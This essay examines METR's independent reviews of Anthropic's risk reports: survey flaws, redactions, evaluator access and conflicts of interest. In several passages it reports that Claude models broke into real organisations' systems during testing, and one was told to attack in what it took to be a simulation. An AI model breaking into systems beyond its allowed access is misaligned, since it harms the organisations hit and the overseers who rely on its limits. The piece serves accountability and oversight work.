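Knowing about the break-in might not have changed METR's conclusion. The model was an early version running without the usual safeguards against hacking, and someone had told it to carry out an attack in what was supposed to be a simulation. But METR had said its confidence rested partly on Opus 4.6 having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A serious incident in testing would at least have been a reason to look for others.

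METR had warned about this kind of gap in October 2025, about three months before the January break-in. It advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents and to share them with reviewers, so that a claim to have found none would be more convincing.

METR eventually helped uncover the break-in, because Anthropic came across the records of it while gathering raw transcripts that METR had requested. Two dozen questions about a report had not brought the break-in to light.

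At least one of Anthropic's errors made a model look less safe rather than safer. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It later told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's abilities but slightly more likely to expect mistakes in the other experiments.

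### Sixteen employees and one missing answer

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also rated the danger from automated research as "very low". A model able to do researchers' work could speed up AI development, or research in other dangerous fields, beyond people's ability to control it. Opus 4.6 had already done so well on most of the company's tests of autonomous work that the tests could not rule this out, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead.

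The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Of the 16 participants, three initially thought this was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

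One of the five never gave a direct answer, but Anthropic had counted that person as a "no". METR raised this as a significant issue in its original review. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, dropped the issue because METR expected Anthropic to correct the text. The error affected only one of 16 answers, but that person's first response had pointed towards danger.

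Contacting only the people with alarming answers can produce a reassuring result even if nobody pressures them. Suppose 4 of 16 employees think the model meets the threshold and 12 think it doesn't, but a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the wrong answer. The survey would record 6 answers of "yes", 3 of them mistaken. If the company then questions only those 6 people, it will correct the 3 mistakes and be left with 3, one fewer than the truth, because it never finds the person who answered "no" by mistake. Ditto and Lopez found a similar double standard in their enzyme experiment.

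METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also pointed to wording in the survey that could have nudged people towards answering that the model was not capable enough. Employees read in the introduction that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached a threshold in the company's safety policy, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

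Employees' answers could not have justified the "very low" rating, even if they were honest and careful, because the lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have chosen the same option as one who thought it was 0.1%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

METR also objected that a model could be dangerous without replacing researchers entirely. If AI did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, progress could still become much faster.

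The reviewers concluded that they would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based on the evidence in Anthropic's original report alone. They accepted it because of other evidence, including their own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. The lack of such reports is better evidence than the lack of known break-ins was, because many outsiders had used Opus 4.6 and would have had good reason to announce such a result. But this evidence became available only after Anthropic had published its rating, so it can support the rating without showing that Anthropic had enough evidence for it at the time.

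Readers could easily miss how severe this criticism was, because METR labels an issue "critical" only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. METR considered the company's own evidence inadequate, but it didn't label any issue critical because the outside evidence supported the conclusion. The review covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and it came after Anthropic had rated its newest and more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview.

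### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic gave METR much more evidence for its next assessment of automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training and the researchers who could explain them. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

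The evaluators could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

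The staff who wrote the private version knew that the factor might exceed two, so desirability bias doesn't explain why the company stated publicly that it was below two. Whoever chose what to publish may have wanted to sound reassuring, to hide details from competitors, or simply to report the central estimate, which was below two.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review appeared 16 weeks after 15 July, which is a long time if AI is speeding up R&D.

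Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, but Brinsa reports that other assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. The benchmarks alone could therefore fit either almost no change in pace or a near tripling.

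METR had further evidence to choose between these possibilities, but readers can't see most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

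The first three reviews involved less sensitive evidence and hardly any redactions. As METR has gained access to more important evidence, it has been able to publish a smaller share of what it relies on. Readers are better off than if they had only the developer's word, but they now rely on METR's judgment, which they also can't check.

METR published an alarming result, but this isn't strong evidence that it can resist pressure from Anthropic, because the company may not have minded the result. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. It would be stronger evidence if METR published a finding that Anthropic had publicly denied.

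Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the evaluators don't seem to have started out looking for alarming results. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work. Based on their assessment and Anthropic's policy, she thought the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed. Her view goes further than METR's formal verdict on the July models, though she was writing about evidence that ran until October.

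### Who lets the reviewers in

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Anthropic requires evaluators to have relevant expertise and hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

Six METR staff now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic doesn't pay METR for this work, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). METR also refuses donations from AI companies' employees, and gets its money from individuals, charities and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. But it discloses that AI companies have given it free model access and usage credits, which it uses for research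 and engineering as well as for evaluations.

Anthropic has also given up its right to block publication. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

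Anthropic apparently never used its veto on the earlier reviews, so losing it matters less than it might seem. It let METR publish a finding that the evidence on automated research was inadequate. It had also let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so people would probably have noticed if one had never appeared. A veto's effect on what reviewers write is harder to observe. They might soften a criticism to avoid a dispute, although METR wrote in 2025 that Anthropic's check of the text had not changed the conclusions or tone.

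Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. A bank can't remove its examiners because it dislikes their findings. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job.

Gyges also objects that METR is too close to the people it assesses. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre where some AI company staff are also based. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and that METR would probably have to step aside under the same standard.

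Such a rule might also exclude many of the people who know how to test the most advanced models, since the field is small. The concern also extends beyond money, because Moore and colleagues found that advisers on a fixed fee still favoured the side they were advising. Evaluators who share an office with Anthropic's risk team will learn more about the company's models, but they may also come to see problems the way the team does. Nobody has measured how large that effect is for AI evaluators.

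Anthropic still decides which evaluators to admit. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. More evaluators would make the company less dependent on one group's judgment, especially if they made their ratings separately. But if Anthropic chose all of them, it could still favour people it expected to be sympathetic. The Gujarat audit scheme prevented this by assigning auditors at random.

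### The investigation of Anthropic's break-ins

METR has also agreed to investigate the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The terms are broader than those of the early reviews. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic lets its employees share confidential information with the investigators. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

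If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, they ended on 4 November. On 5 December, METR's home page listed its investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, but no report on Anthropic's incidents. The delay could have many innocent causes. METR was also completing its large assessment of research speed at the time, and the transcripts are long because the model worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each run.

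The findings would be unusually useful for judging bias at Anthropic, which has already published two accounts of three of these incidents, a lenient one in July and a harsher one in September. If METR judged the models' conduct more harshly than the September account did, that would suggest Anthropic had not corrected its first account enough. If METR were more lenient, Anthropic might have overcorrected under public pressure. But METR's investigators will already know Anthropic's September verdict, so their judgment won't be fully independent.

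### What evaluators stand to gain

METR depends on AI companies for access, which gives it a reason to be lenient. It also has reasons to find danger. Its donors presumably care about the risks from AI, and it might struggle to attract money or attention if it kept finding nothing to worry about. Its staff may have joined because they were already worried. These opposing pressures may not cancel out in any particular review.

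METR's record so far doesn't settle which is stronger. It has accepted Anthropic's low ratings in all four reviews. A lenient reviewer would do that, but so would a fair one if the ratings were right. METR's criticisms are more informative, because a reviewer who only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have written that the company's main evidence could not support its conclusion.

A developer could test reviewers by giving them some reports with known flaws. It could, for example, remove a real incident from the evidence, or insert an experiment that doesn't support the claim drawn from it, and see whether they notice. In its 2025 review, METR recommended that Anthropic test its automated monitors in a similar way, using either incidents that people had already identified or models with deliberately created faults. To be fair to the reviewers, someone else would have to choose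 the flaws and tell them afterwards what the flaws were.

Reviewers could also make their own forecasts easier to check. In 2025 METR recommended that Anthropic make more predictions of how models would perform, and in March 2026 it criticised Anthropic for a "relative lack of falsifiable predictions" about the long tasks that Opus 4.6 could complete. But when METR agrees that a risk is "very low", it gives no probability or deadline either.

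### From invitation to obligation

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's, so they could check whether the company was following its safety practices and report incidents. His rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea, according to IT之家. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies including Anthropic also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But by mid-October, OpenAI had not announced a plan to bring evaluators in.

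When access is voluntary, a company that expects a good review has more reason to invite evaluators than one that expects a bad review, so the published reviews could make the industry look safer than it is. A company's willingness to give access can also change with its incentives. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public at a valuation of more than $2 trillion, and was under pressure to assure investors that safety problems would not get in the way. This increases both the benefit to the company of a favourable outside review and the harm from an unfavourable one.

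Critics of Anthropic's arrangement want stronger government regulation instead. A law could give evaluators access that a company can't withdraw, and could let a regulator choose the evaluators. To find incidents nobody had looked for, evaluators would also need the right to search raw records, including those held by a developer's testing partners. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests that one outside partner had built.

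Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give legislators the evidence that METR saw and that was redacted for the public. They would need technical advisers to interpret it, and those advisers might come from the same small circle as METR's staff. But if a second team read the unredacted evidence and wrote down its own estimate before learning METR's, readers would have a way to check the reviewers, which they lack now.
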